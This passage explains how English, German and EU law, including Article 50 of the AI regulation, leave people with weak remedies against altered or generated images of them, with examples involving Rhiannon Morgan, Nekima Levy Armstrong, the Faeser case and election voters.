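The EU regulation allows national laws that protect people's image, privacy and dignity, and some countries have strong ones. Those laws don't help Rhiannon Morgan, because the law of England and Wales recognises no general right to control one's own image. Nobody has established who or what smoothed her skin in the newsletter, so she might not know whom to sue even if she had such a right.

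The edit that made Nekima Levy Armstrong appear to cry wasn't sexual either, so a person in her position has to rely on laws such as defamation, which require her to show that the picture conveyed something false and damaging about her. In the Faeser case, two German courts disagreed about how to read an altered photograph with a sentence written on it, and a court could find a crying face even harder to interpret.

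The voters have the least protection. Article 50 requires disclosure and a hidden mark, but the provider could still lawfully make the picture. No single voter has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A regulator might fine the campaign, but probably not until after the votes are counted.
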